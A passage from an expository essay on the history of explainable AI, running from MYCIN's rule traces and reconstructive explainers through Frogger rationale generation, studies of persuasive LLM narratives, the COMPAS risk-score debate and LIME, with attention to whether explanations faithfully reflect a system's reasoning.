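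The most useful comparison may be with the patients' actual treatment. MYCIN and the treating doctors both covered the organism in every case, but MYCIN used fewer drugs. The doctors prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been enough.

The raters saw only the prescriptions, so the study gives no evidence about the explanations. A survey by Teach and Shortliffe, *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, suggests that doctors cared a great deal about explanations. It asked 146 physicians how important various abilities would be in a computer consultant, on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions came first, averaging 1.42. Common sense scored 0.75, and simulating physicians' thought processes scored 0.64. "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" scored −0.45, so on average the physicians did not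 insist on it.

They would apparently accept a fallible program if they could check its reasons. But 85 of the 146 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 were the 41% who answered a mailing. Almost half had no experience with computers. The survey also did not cover what kind of explanation they wanted, which turned out to be the harder question.

### What the rules left out

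William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN team, used the system's rules to tutor medical students through his program GUIDON, and was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations helped them. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983, he traced the problem to the rules.

His simplest example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and teeth and can permanently blacken the teeth, but neither fact appears in the rule. A student who typed WHY would learn that MYCIN needed the patient's age to apply the tetracycline rule. Although the trace of MYCIN's reasoning was exact and complete, no further questions would tell her that the rule existed because of the damage to teeth.

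Rule 543 has the same gap. If a patient with bacterial meningitis takes corticosteroids, the rule raises the suspicion of *E. coli* (0.4) and two other organisms. The rule rests on the causal argument that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. Clancey did not think every rule needed such an argument. Some rules only classify an organism by its properties, and others state facts about the world, such as that male patients are not pregnant. But students could not make sense of the causal rules without knowing more medicine.

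Even the order of MYCIN's questions could mislead. MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids because it tried its rules in numerical order and someone had entered Rule 535 before Rule 543. A doctor who asks in that order may have a reason for it, so a student who studied the trace to learn how an expert approaches a case could mistake the order of data entry for an expert's strategy.

Clancey found that physicians, when asked for the missing reasons, very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. When they did offer reasons, they spoke so slowly and tentatively that he doubted they were reporting steps they had consciously taken. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) called such justifications post hoc design rationales, which help later readers interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it correct. He also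 had second thoughts about presenting the rules as what the doctors knew, and wrote that a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

### Adding the reasons back

One response was to store more medical knowledge and show each user a suitable part of it. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, built a prototype in which every concept had a complexity score and every user had a level of expertise. When asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, the program showed a near-beginner that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. A user who wanted more detail also saw that the calcium comes from bone and passes into the urine. The short answer omitted steps but did not invent any, so it met Wallis and Shortliffe's requirement that explanations adequately represent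 the program's reasoning.

William Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) went further by recording the reasons while it created the program. Swartout worked with an existing program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is slightly too high. As Lacave and Díez (2004) describe it in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, XPLAIN held a network of medical causes and effects and a set of general principles for treatment. An automatic programmer used this knowledge to break an abstract goal into smaller ones until it reached operations that a computer could carry out. It saved every step, and a translator turned the steps into English.

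Suppose the resulting program lowers the dose for a patient with too much calcium in her blood. MYCIN could have cited only the rule for doing so. XPLAIN could look up the two pieces of knowledge behind the rule: high calcium and digitalis can both disturb the heart's rhythm, and, as a general principle, patients should get less of a drug when they already have a condition that adds to its dangers. This justification was faithful in a way that a textbook paragraph would not have been, because the automatic programmer had derived the rule from that knowledge.

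This approach required someone to write down the causes and principles before any program existed. Fennel and Johannes, in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, suggested a less laborious version, in which engineers write "IF, THEN, BECAUSE" rules from their first interviews with the experts. They compared a finished expert system to compiled software, which no longer contains the programmers' comments.

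Some evidence suggests that justifications were worth the effort. In 1995 Richard Ye and Paul Johnson published an experiment in which 20 practising auditors judged the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing. The auditors could see traces of the rules, justifications for them, and accounts of the system's overall strategy. Justifications increased their acceptance of the system's conclusions the most. But greater acceptance is an improvement only when the advice is good, and the experiment did not show that the auditors had become better at noticing when the system was wrong.

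### A separate line of explanation

All these designs rested on the assumption that an explanation should start from what the program had done. Michael Wick and William Thompson dropped that assumption. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), they argued that traces suit the engineers who maintain a system far better than its users, and that a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add knowledge. They had first made the proposal in *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989). They saw explanation as a problem in its own right that a separate program should solve.

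In their prototype, REX, the expert system passed clues about its reasoning through a filter, which selected the ones the explainer would receive. The explainer then searched its own body of knowledge for a path that connected those clues to the conclusion, and a final module put the path into English. Wick and Thompson called this path the *line of explanation*, to distinguish it from the expert system's *line of reasoning*.

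MYCIN never had such an explainer, but its steroid rule shows what one would change. In MYCIN's line of reasoning, the patient has bacterial meningitis and takes corticosteroids, so Rule 543 gives *E. coli* a certainty of 0.4. The explainer would receive the steroids and the *E. coli* as clues, look for a connection in a medical textbook, and report that steroids weaken the immune system, which lets gut bacteria such as *E. coli* invade. A student would learn far more from this than from the rule. The explanation is true of the patient's body, but it doesn't describe how the program reached its conclusion, because no step in MYCIN's calculation involved the immune system.

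Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, defended this by pointing to human experts, who do not remember most of the steps they took to solve a problem. When they explain a solution, they combine what they do remember with other knowledge, including what they have read in textbooks. Wick suggested that this freedom may be part of why their explanations are so good. In his view, if a system's method were too complicated for a user, the explainer could present a different, simpler method that leads to the same answer. He also summarised a workshop where most participants agreed that explanation deserved equal standing with problem solving, an idea that had caused heated arguments in 1988 and 1990.

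The comparison with people explains why reconstructed accounts sound natural. It is weak evidence that these accounts are safe to rely on, because psychologists have found that people do not reliably report their own reasons.

A sound explanation can hide a bad inference, and rules that Clancey prints show how. MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weak defences against infection. If the doctor says no, MYCIN uses one rule to conclude with full certainty that the patient is not immunosuppressed, then uses Rule 395 to conclude, also with full certainty, that he has not received corticosteroids. Suppose the doctor was thinking of cancer and transplants and forgot the steroids that her patient takes for asthma. MYCIN will rule out steroids without asking about them, Rule 543 will not apply, and the program may choose a drug that does not work against *E. coli*.

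A trace would let her find the mistake. If she asked how MYCIN had concluded that the patient had not received steroids, it would cite Rule 395 and the question she had answered. A reconstructive explainer would instead try to justify the prescription. It could link the patient's age and test results to the usual causes of meningitis, and those causes to the drug. Every sentence would be medically sound, but none would mention steroids.

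Fennel and Johannes were uneasy about this at the time. They accepted that an explanation need not show the whole reasoning process, but they thought it should convey at least a "feeling" for the structure of the problem and how the system had searched for a solution. Wick's answer was that a separate explainer can act as a check, because a conclusion it cannot justify from independent knowledge may well rest on a bad rule or a missing exception. He is right about rules that make no medical sense, but the check would still miss the forgotten steroids, because the drug MYCIN chose is reasonable for most patients.

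### Why hand-written expertise stalled

Reconstructive explanation arrived when expert systems were already in decline. According to Confalonieri (2020), interest in explainable AI had faded along with them after the mid-1980s. Lacave and Díez found in 2004 that most expert systems' explanations were worse than MYCIN's, and that developers seldom used the newer methods in practice. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use.

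Obtaining the rules was a large part of the trouble. An expert can usually supply only part of what a field knows, and Clancey's interviews suggest that much of that is hard to put into words. Somebody also had to keep reading specialist journals and rewriting the rules for as long as anyone used the program. Yu and colleagues credited MYCIN's good results partly to frequent updates, and one of the test cases called for a drug combination that doctors could then find only in recent specialist journals. XPLAIN and REX needed the same rules plus a second layer of knowledge to explain them.

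Rules without reasons were also brittle. A program that follows the tetracycline rule will refuse the drug to a seven-year-old even if nothing else can save her life. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, an earlier version of Clancey's 1983 paper, notes that an expert can break a rule in an unusual case because he can reason about its justification. A doctor who knows that the rule protects children's teeth can break it when the child's life is at risk. The engineers could have added an exception for this case, but they would have had to anticipate it and every other exception.

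Certainty factors made such repairs harder. Clancey found that in causal rules the factors usually combined judgments of how likely a disease was and how serious it would be to miss it. An engineer who wanted to revise a factor of 0.4 after a new study of how common *E. coli* was could not tell how much of the number reflected frequency.

### The separate explainer in 2026

Models that learn from data avoid most of the work of eliciting rules, but they have no readable rules to print. This has revived Wick and Thompson's idea. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026), a paper from the Australian research agency CSIRO, proposes five design patterns for systems meant to improve people's understanding as well as produce a result. It was prompted partly by AI-generated mathematics, where results can now arrive faster than people can understand them. One of the patterns, the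 "separate explanatory model", is close to what REX did. A complex production model does the task, and a simpler model answers people's questions.

Zhu and colleagues attach conditions that Wick's 1994 defence lacked. Designers must state the explanatory model's scope and assumptions and link it to evidence. If an explanation describes the production model's behaviour, they must compare the two models' predictions, decide in advance how much disagreement is acceptable, and disclose the cases in which the simpler explanatory model is unreliable. If it makes a claim about the world, such as that steroids let gut bacteria invade, they need independent evidence for that claim, because the two models can agree and both be wrong. They must also review the explanatory model whenever the production model or the evidence changes.

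The comparison also has to cover particular groups and borderline cases, because high overall agreement can hide frequent disagreement within a group. Suppose the two models choose the same drug for 970 of 1,000 meningitis patients, but for only five of the 20 who take steroids. The models agree for 97% of patients overall, but the explanation is wrong about the production model for three-quarters of those on steroids.

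The pattern is a proposal that Zhu and colleagues tested only by reasoning through hypothetical cases, but parts of it are already in use. LIME, a popular program, fits a simple model to a complex one's behaviour around a single prediction, and Microsoft and H2O sell tools that approximate a whole model. REX drew on what people knew about the subject, whereas these tools are built from the production model's outputs, so they may not contain any expert knowledge. Zhu and colleagues advise against a second model when a single readable one would do the job well enough, because the second model costs money to validate and users may mistake its simplifications for causes.

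Their comparison tests simulatability, so it cannot show that the two models reach a prescription by the same steps. A doctor who wants to know whether the system failed to account for her patient's steroids would still need a record of what it did.

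## A game-playing agent that explains itself in players' words

The separate explainers of the 1980s and 1990s worked from knowledge that engineers had written down in advance. In the late 2010s, Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tried using recordings of people talking, which took less effort to gather. People played *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river, jumping from log to log, and said why they made each move. A neural network then learned to produce similar sentences for a computer-controlled frog. The researchers called this *rationale generation*.

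The computer's frog learned to play by Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a number for each combination of situation and move, which estimates how much reward will follow if the frog makes that move. It corrects these numbers over many games and eventually chooses the move with the highest number. A mechanistic explanation of a step to the right might be that "right" scored 7.2, "up" 6.8 and "left" 1.5 (these figures are invented). This explanation is exact, but it would mean little to most people watching the game.

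### From spoken reasons to generated ones

In *Rationalization* (2017), Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues collected 225 pairs of moves and reasons from 12 players. They then wrote a grammar, a set of rules that produced sentences like the players' for every situation in the game, so each test case had a right answer. On three different maps, the network's sentence matched the right rule in 69% to 80% of cases, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule. The right answer was whatever the grammar would produce for that situation, so the test did not check the sentences against the frog's actual reasons. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), which looks back on the project, calls this stage an "existence proof".

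The second version, which Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) describe in *Automated Rationale Generation*, did without the grammar. It worked as follows:

1. A person makes a move. The game pauses for ten seconds and switches on her microphone so that she can give her reason.
2. Software transcribes what she says. She can correct the text immediately, and again after the game while watching a replay of each move.
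3. The program converts the situation into a string of symbols for the objects on the board, and adds the frog's position, the move and the number of lives left.
4. A network of a kind common in machine translation learns from these pairs. One half encodes the string of symbols as numbers, and the other half turns those numbers into a sentence, word by word.
5. When the computer's frog moves, the network receives the string for that move and produces a sentence.

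Sixty players supplied more than 2,000 pairs. The researchers trained one network on only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog and another on the whole board. For the same step to the right, the first network's explanation referred to cars to the left and in front. The second network's explanation was "I moved right to be more centered", with the added reason that this left more time to react to cars from either side.

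Neither sentence describes how the frog chose its move. The network receives the board and the move, but not the Q-learning table, whose numbers determined the move. If a skilled frog and a frog that moves at random both step right on the same board, the network produces the same sentence for both. The table itself doesn't contain a reason such as "to be more centered". Ehsan and colleagues write that rationales need not reveal an agent's true decision process, and that people who need a more technical explanation may have to get it by other means. They dropped their earlier term, "rationalization", partly because it can suggest making excuses.

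### What viewers thought of the sentences

In the 2017 study, 53 people imagined being trapped inside a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch their food. They watched videos of three robots that moved identically. One gave generated reasons for its moves, another only announced them, with statements such as "I will move right", and the third gave numbers from its calculations. Most people ranked the robot with reasons first and the one with numbers last, and all the differences were statistically significant. One participant wrote that the robot with reasons "felt like a friend rather than a robot". But the comparison was weak, because neither of the other robots gave a reason that a layperson could use.

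The 2019 paper reports two more studies. In the first, 128 people watched five videos, each showing a single move with three sentences to explain it. One sentence came from the network. Another was the best human explanation of that move, chosen by three researchers, and the third was a human explanation picked at random from the whole collection. Participants rated each sentence on a five-point scale for four qualities:

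- *confidence*: whether it made them confident that the frog could do its task
- *human-likeness*: whether it looked like the work of a human
- *adequate justification*: whether it justified the move
- *understandability*: whether it helped them understand why the frog behaved as it did

The generated sentences scored higher than the random ones on all four qualities, and the best human sentences scored higher still. The researchers acknowledge that random sentences are a weak baseline, so outscoring them shows only that the network's output was not nonsense.

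Participants' comments suggest that they judged understandability by whether the sentence fitted the scene and resembled their own thinking. One described the test as "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?" That is a good test of plausibility, but it can't detect whether a sentence is faithful. Participants reported understanding why "the agent" had behaved as it did, even though human players had made all the moves in these videos and the researchers had fed those moves into the network afterwards.

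In the other study, 65 people compared the two networks' sentences directly. The table shows how many preferred each kind.

| Question | Nearby squares only | Whole board |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want after a robot's mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

Many people wanted the longer sentences for practical reasons. One hoped to "catch mistakes earlier", and another wanted to find and fix the faulty step in the robot's reasoning. These rationales can't support such repairs. If a frog drowns because one number in its table is too high, the network will still produce a sentence about logs. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that people preferred detailed rationales for forming a stable mental model of the agent. But they never asked anyone to predict the frog's next move, so their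 studies don't show whether those mental models were accurate.

### The defence that people do the same

Ehsan and colleagues based their method on the observation that people are not always conscious of the reasons for their behaviour and, when pressed, may make up something plausible on the spot. Listeners still accept such explanations as some insight into the speaker's mind, so on this view it would be odd to demand more from a machine.

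The classic evidence comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour with general theories about what causes such behaviour, much as an outside observer would.

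In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After three of the choices, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even when the researchers counted everyone who later reported a suspicion. In most of the remaining trials, people gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some praised details that only the switched photograph had, such as earrings. They sounded as certain as they did about their real choices. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*.

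These experiments show that a sincere, detailed reason can be false, but not that human reasons usually are, because the researchers had hidden the real cause. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people are often right when the cause is obvious. A driver who says she braked because a child ran into the road is almost certainly right.

The Frogger network's explanations will often be roughly right too. A well-trained frog's table gives low numbers to moves that end under a car, so "to avoid the cars" is a reasonable summary of the reason for many moves. But this holds only when the frog plays for the same reasons people do, and Ehsan and colleagues chose the game partly because learning programs do not learn to play it like humans.

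People can also answer questions about their reasons. If a player says she moved right to avoid a truck, a friend can ask what she would have done without the truck, and can object if she later jumps in front of one. Her answers may not reveal what caused the first move, since Johansson and Hall's participants also answered when asked, but being questioned gives her a reason to act consistently with what she said. Even mistaken accounts may affect later behaviour. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found that when people chose between the same faces again, they tended to prefer the one they had wrongly been told they chose. The frog's sentences can't influence its later moves, because the sentence network has no connection back to the table. Viewers also couldn't question the frog, which Ehsan and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest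 letting users reject a rationale or ask for another.

When a person gives a reason, a listener also learns things the person didn't say. If a friend says he jumped back to avoid falling into the river, she can infer that he was watching the edge of the log and would avoid other falls too, because she would behave in much the same way. The same inference may be wrong for a frog controlled by a table of numbers.

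### How listeners fill in the rest

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) analyses how people make such inferences about AI systems, drawing on research into how people ordinarily explain behaviour. People look for an actor with a certain view of the world, for what caused that view, and for outside events that affected the result but not the actor's view. They also compare what happened with a case in which the result would have been different.

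In their example, a self-driving car hits a wall. Debris on its camera makes the software mistake a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign. The car goes too fast, hits a bump that nobody could have seen, and leaves the road. A listener will probably treat the 50 km/h limit as the car's belief, the debris as the cause of that belief, and the bump as bad luck. She will then expect a car with a clean camera to read the sign correctly.

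When an explanation leaves out one of these parts, listeners tend to supply it themselves. According to Jacovi and colleagues, sentences like those Ehsan's network generates describe what the system represents but not what caused the representation. Suppose an image classifier labels a cat a carnivore "because it has whiskers". Most people will assume the program detected the cat's whiskers, but it may have mistaken long blades of grass for them. If it did, anyone who trusts the explanation will be surprised when the program labels an animal without whiskers a carnivore because it is standing in long grass.

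The same thing could happen in Frogger. A badly trained frog might move up whenever the square ahead is empty, even if a truck is about to enter it. On a quiet road, the network might generate the explanation that the path was clear and it was safe to go. A viewer would conclude that the frog checks for traffic, and would learn otherwise only when it stepped in front of a truck.

Expertise doesn't fully protect people from this habit. Jacovi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ehsan and others in which both computer science students and laypeople attributed human-like thinking to AI systems based on their explanations. The effect was stronger when the explanations were in natural language.

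Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if further observations don't contradict the listener's mental model. They do not conclude that every explanation must be faithful, and they point out that people accept explanations from one another without any guarantee of correctness. By this standard, a viewer who watched the frog for hours without being surprised would have understood something, regardless of what the table contained. But they also think that a good explanation is interactive, so that people can test and correct their ideas. The participants who rated the Frogger sentences in 2019 saw five moves and had no way to test their ideas.

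### Whether a good story improves decisions

Language models can now write fluent explanations for almost any prediction, and people like these explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which general users found such narratives more convincing than plain SHAP scores in 93% of cases. In their own May 2026 experiment, Marusich and colleagues tested whether narratives also help people decide correctly.

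They recruited 320 people and divided them equally among eight conditions. Half judged whether a student would pass a course, and half judged whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. For each task, one group saw no narrative, and the other three saw a narrative from the same model in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style, with a different style for each group. Each participant made 20 judgments and learned after each one whether it was correct.

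The narratives did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected the persuasive ones to reduce it. The kind of explanation did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). People followed it clearly more often with neutral narratives than with the prediction alone. The increase for somewhat persuasive narratives fell just short of significance, and the extreme ones seem to have put some people off.

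Following the AI more didn't improve accuracy, even though the AI was right more often than not. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra reliance occurred when the AI was wrong. For example, suppose an AI gets 70 of 100 cases right. If a narrative makes people follow it 5 percentage points more often when it is right and 12 points more often when it is wrong, they gain 3.5 correct answers and lose 3.6, so the effects nearly cancel out. Participants were better at telling which predictions to reject when they saw the prediction alone.

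GPT-4o is far behind the best models of late 2026. The researchers compared its narratives with those of newer models and did not expect very different results, but they have not repeated the experiment with people. Participants also could not ask the model questions, so the interactive explanations that Jacovi and colleagues recommend could still help.

### Explanations as placebos

A narrative could also raise people's confidence simply because it is there. The classic study of empty reasons is *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz (1978), in which a stranger with five pages to copy asked to go first at a photocopier. Without a reason, 60% of people agreed. When the stranger added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed, about as many as when the stranger claimed to be in a rush. When the stranger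 had 20 pages to copy, the empty reason worked no better than none, so people did pay attention to the reason when agreeing meant a longer wait.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on AI narratives in *Quality Without Usefulness*, with language models as judges instead of people. A statistical model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and the judges estimated how far off each forecast would be by choosing one of four ranges. Their input always included the data, the SHAP scores and the forecasting model's general accuracy. In some conditions it also included a narrative, either for that forecast or, as a placebo, for a different week.

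| Narrative shown | Correct answers | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content. The evidence is suggestive but thin. The increases are small, the one for the placebo just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and failing to find a difference between real and placebo narratives does not prove that they work equally well.

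Another of their experiments found a larger effect. The researchers corrupted the data by making past electricity use look too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones, then asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges spotted 30% of the unreliable forecasts without a narrative but only 15% with one. The narratives gave false reassurance even though they accurately described how the model had used the corrupted figures. They did not warn that the figures themselves looked wrong.

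Lukassen and colleagues use the term "Quality-Usefulness Gap" for their finding that narratives that scored highly for clarity and plausibility did not improve accuracy in any of their five experiments. They suspect the gap is larger for humans, but only experiments with humans can settle that. For now, Marusich's study is the better evidence about people, and it also found that reliance increased but accuracy did not.

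### The case for "Explanatory AI"

Some researchers still think users' understanding should come first. *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) argues that conventional methods answer "How did the AI decide?" when most users want to know "Why does this make sense?" It proposes "Explanatory AI", in which a language model explains a recommendation in terms of the user's work, adapts to her level of knowledge and answers follow-up questions. The model could also explain things unrelated to an AI decision, such as why nurses turn stroke patients every two hours. Developers and auditors would keep using the conventional methods.

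The proposal draws on interviews with six nursing staff in Germany. They wanted systems that "talk like a human being, not like a manual", and help justifying their decisions in patients' records. None asked how a model works. The interviews are useful evidence of what carers want, but the staff were describing their needs in advance. Someone who has never been misled by a system has little reason to ask about its algorithm. Meske and colleagues say they have no evidence that Explanatory AI improves comprehension, decisions or safety.

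Their position on faithfulness has also become stricter. The first version of the paper allowed a "looser alignment" with the model in exchange for plausibility. A revised version, which a journal accepted in September 2026, allows an explanation to leave out details but never to give reasons that the model's decision does not support. A system that cannot verify an explanation should normally withhold it or mark it as unverified. Under this rule, the Frogger sentences could be acceptable as lessons in how to play, since much of what players say about cars and logs is true of the game, but not as accounts of why the computer's frog moved.

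An example from the first version shows how easily a fluent sentence can break the rule. A hospital system recommends a lower dose of blood pressure medication, and SHAP gives the contributions as +0.12 for age, −0.08 for recent blood pressure readings and +0.15 for kidney tests. The friendlier explanation gives the patient's good readings and some decline in her kidney function as reasons for lowering the dose. But their scores have opposite signs, so one of them must have counted against the recommendation. The explanation makes medical sense, so a nurse who saw only that sentence would have no reason to doubt it.

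## Explaining a criminal risk score and a credit score

American courts use computed scores when they decide who waits for trial in jail, so a wrong explanation of a score can harm someone. One of the best-known scoring tools is COMPAS, which Northpointe (now Equivant) sells to predict whether a defendant will commit a new offence within two years. Officials collect up to 137 facts about the defendant through a questionnaire, and a formula turns some of them into scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe keeps the formula secret, so outsiders who want to explain a score have to work backwards from the results.

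### What ProPublica found

The news organisation ProPublica tried this in 2016. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them with criminal records. They then fitted a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the letting agency's, to data on 6,172 defendants. It predicted who would get a medium or high COMPAS score (5 or above). Its inputs were race, sex, age band, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person actually reoffended within two years.

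Being Black added 0.477 to a defendant's total. The table converts the totals into probabilities of a medium or high score for men who faced a felony charge and did not reoffend.

| Defendant | White | Black | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25–45, no earlier offences | 18% | 26% | 45% |
| Under 25, three earlier offences | 64% | 74% | 16% |

ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, the figure in the top row. The weight for race is the same in both rows, but it makes less relative difference to people who would probably have scored high anyway.

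ProPublica's other main evidence was a comparison of error rates, which did not depend on the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. Yet a medium or high score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received one reoffended. Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about which of these comparisons shows whether a score is fair.

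### Race or age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, repeated ProPublica's regression and confirmed that a formula that includes race predicts COMPAS scores well, but they denied that this shows how COMPAS works.

Their argument starts with age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula that multiplies age by a fixed weight, so each extra year should lower the score by the same amount. Rudin and her colleagues checked this by plotting the lowest score at each age. These scores should belong to people with nothing else against them, such as a criminal record, and under the published formula they should fall on a straight line. Instead the line bent. The general score dropped by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.033 a year up to about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. (These are raw scores, before Northpointe converts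 them to the 1–10 scale.)

ProPublica's regression had only three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. On the curve that Rudin and her colleagues estimated, a 26-year-old scores 0.78 points higher than a 44-year-old because of age alone, although both are in the middle band. As an exaggerated example, suppose that all the Black defendants in that band were 26 and all the white defendants were 44. A regression that treats them as the same age would give race a large weight to account for the 0.78 points, even if COMPAS used only age. In the Broward data, race does correlate with both age and criminal history, though far less strongly than in this example.

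Rudin and her colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict what was left. Adding race barely helped, reducing the typical error of their most accurate method from 0.521 to 0.506 for the general score. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

They acknowledge that they could not verify this because only Northpointe has the formula. They also lacked data on the 12 questionnaire items about work and education and the 10 about substance abuse. After they removed the effect of age, criminal history explained surprisingly little of the remaining variation in scores, so COMPAS may depend heavily on questions such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Such questions could put Black defendants at a disadvantage even if the formula does not use race. The reanalysis therefore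 gives good reason to doubt that ProPublica's regression described the formula, but it does not show that the formula is fair.

ProPublica had already defended the regression in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, where the reporters wrote that they were looking for a relationship between race and high scores after controlling for other factors. Nobody needs the formula to establish that pattern in the scores. The age bands still weaken the claim, because people the regression treated as similar could be almost 20 years apart in age. This objection doesn't affect the difference in error rates, but Rudin and her colleagues found that a model using only a defendant's age would be as unfair as COMPAS by that measure.

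Northpointe's own explanation was no better. The company replied that the formula in its guide for practitioners was "clearly informal" and that the guide was not the place to discuss how it had transformed the variables. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker answered that the "informal description" was an equation, and that practitioners and reporters could easily take it literally, as they had. If COMPAS uses age differently from the way the formula shows, the company gave COMPAS users an unfaithful explanation.

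Secrecy also makes individual mistakes hard to find. Rudin and her colleagues describe a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, who received the lowest possible score for violence. A clerk may have mistyped his record, or the formula may give it little weight. Nobody outside the company and the agencies that use COMPAS can tell which.

### How LIME approximates one decision

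ProPublica fitted one formula to thousands of scores. LIME, the program that fits a simple model around a single prediction, produces a new formula for each decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Describe the case by facts that a person can understand, such as the words in a document.
2. Make altered copies of the case by removing some of the facts at random, and record the black box's output for each copy.
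3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a short weighted sum to the outputs, so that the closest copies count most.

If f is the black box and g is the simple formula, LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))².

Here z is an altered copy and π(z) is its weight, so L measures how badly g matches f near the case. Ω penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to rule out any formula that uses more than a chosen number of words.

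Suppose a phone company uses a black-box model to estimate the risk that a customer will not pay, and refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 15%. (The figures are invented.) The model estimates a 55% risk for customers who have both moved house recently and opened a new bank account, and 10% for everyone else. One customer has done both. LIME makes copies of this customer's record with some facts removed, and in this example each fact removed halves the copy's weight.

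| Copy of the application | Weight | Black box | LIME's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent move and new account (the customer) | 1 | 55% | 50% |
| Recent move only | 0.5 | 10% | 20% |
| New account only | 0.5 | 10% | 20% |
| Neither | 0.25 | 10% | −10% |

LIME's formula starts at −10% and adds 30 percentage points for each fact. No other weighted sum fits the four outputs better, and the two facts in it are the right ones. But the customer would conclude that each fact counts against her separately, and that the company would still refuse her at 20% if only one of them changed. She would actually pass if either changed, because the black box responds only to the two facts together. In this case, the difference between LIME's formula and the black box affects what she should do next.

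Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it is the full description of the model, and they aim only for faithfulness near the case. They also note that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, a weighted sum may not describe it faithfully. LIME can estimate how well its formula fits the copies and show the user the result. A phone company that reported this estimate would at least warn the customer that the explanation left something out.

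When a case has many facts, LIME can try only a sample of the possible copies, which is another source of error. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

LIME is more convincing as a tool for finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer who sees this knows that the program will fail on messages from elsewhere, even if LIME's weights are slightly off. A defendant or a borrower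 needs more precision to decide whether to contest a decision.

### Rudin's case for readable models

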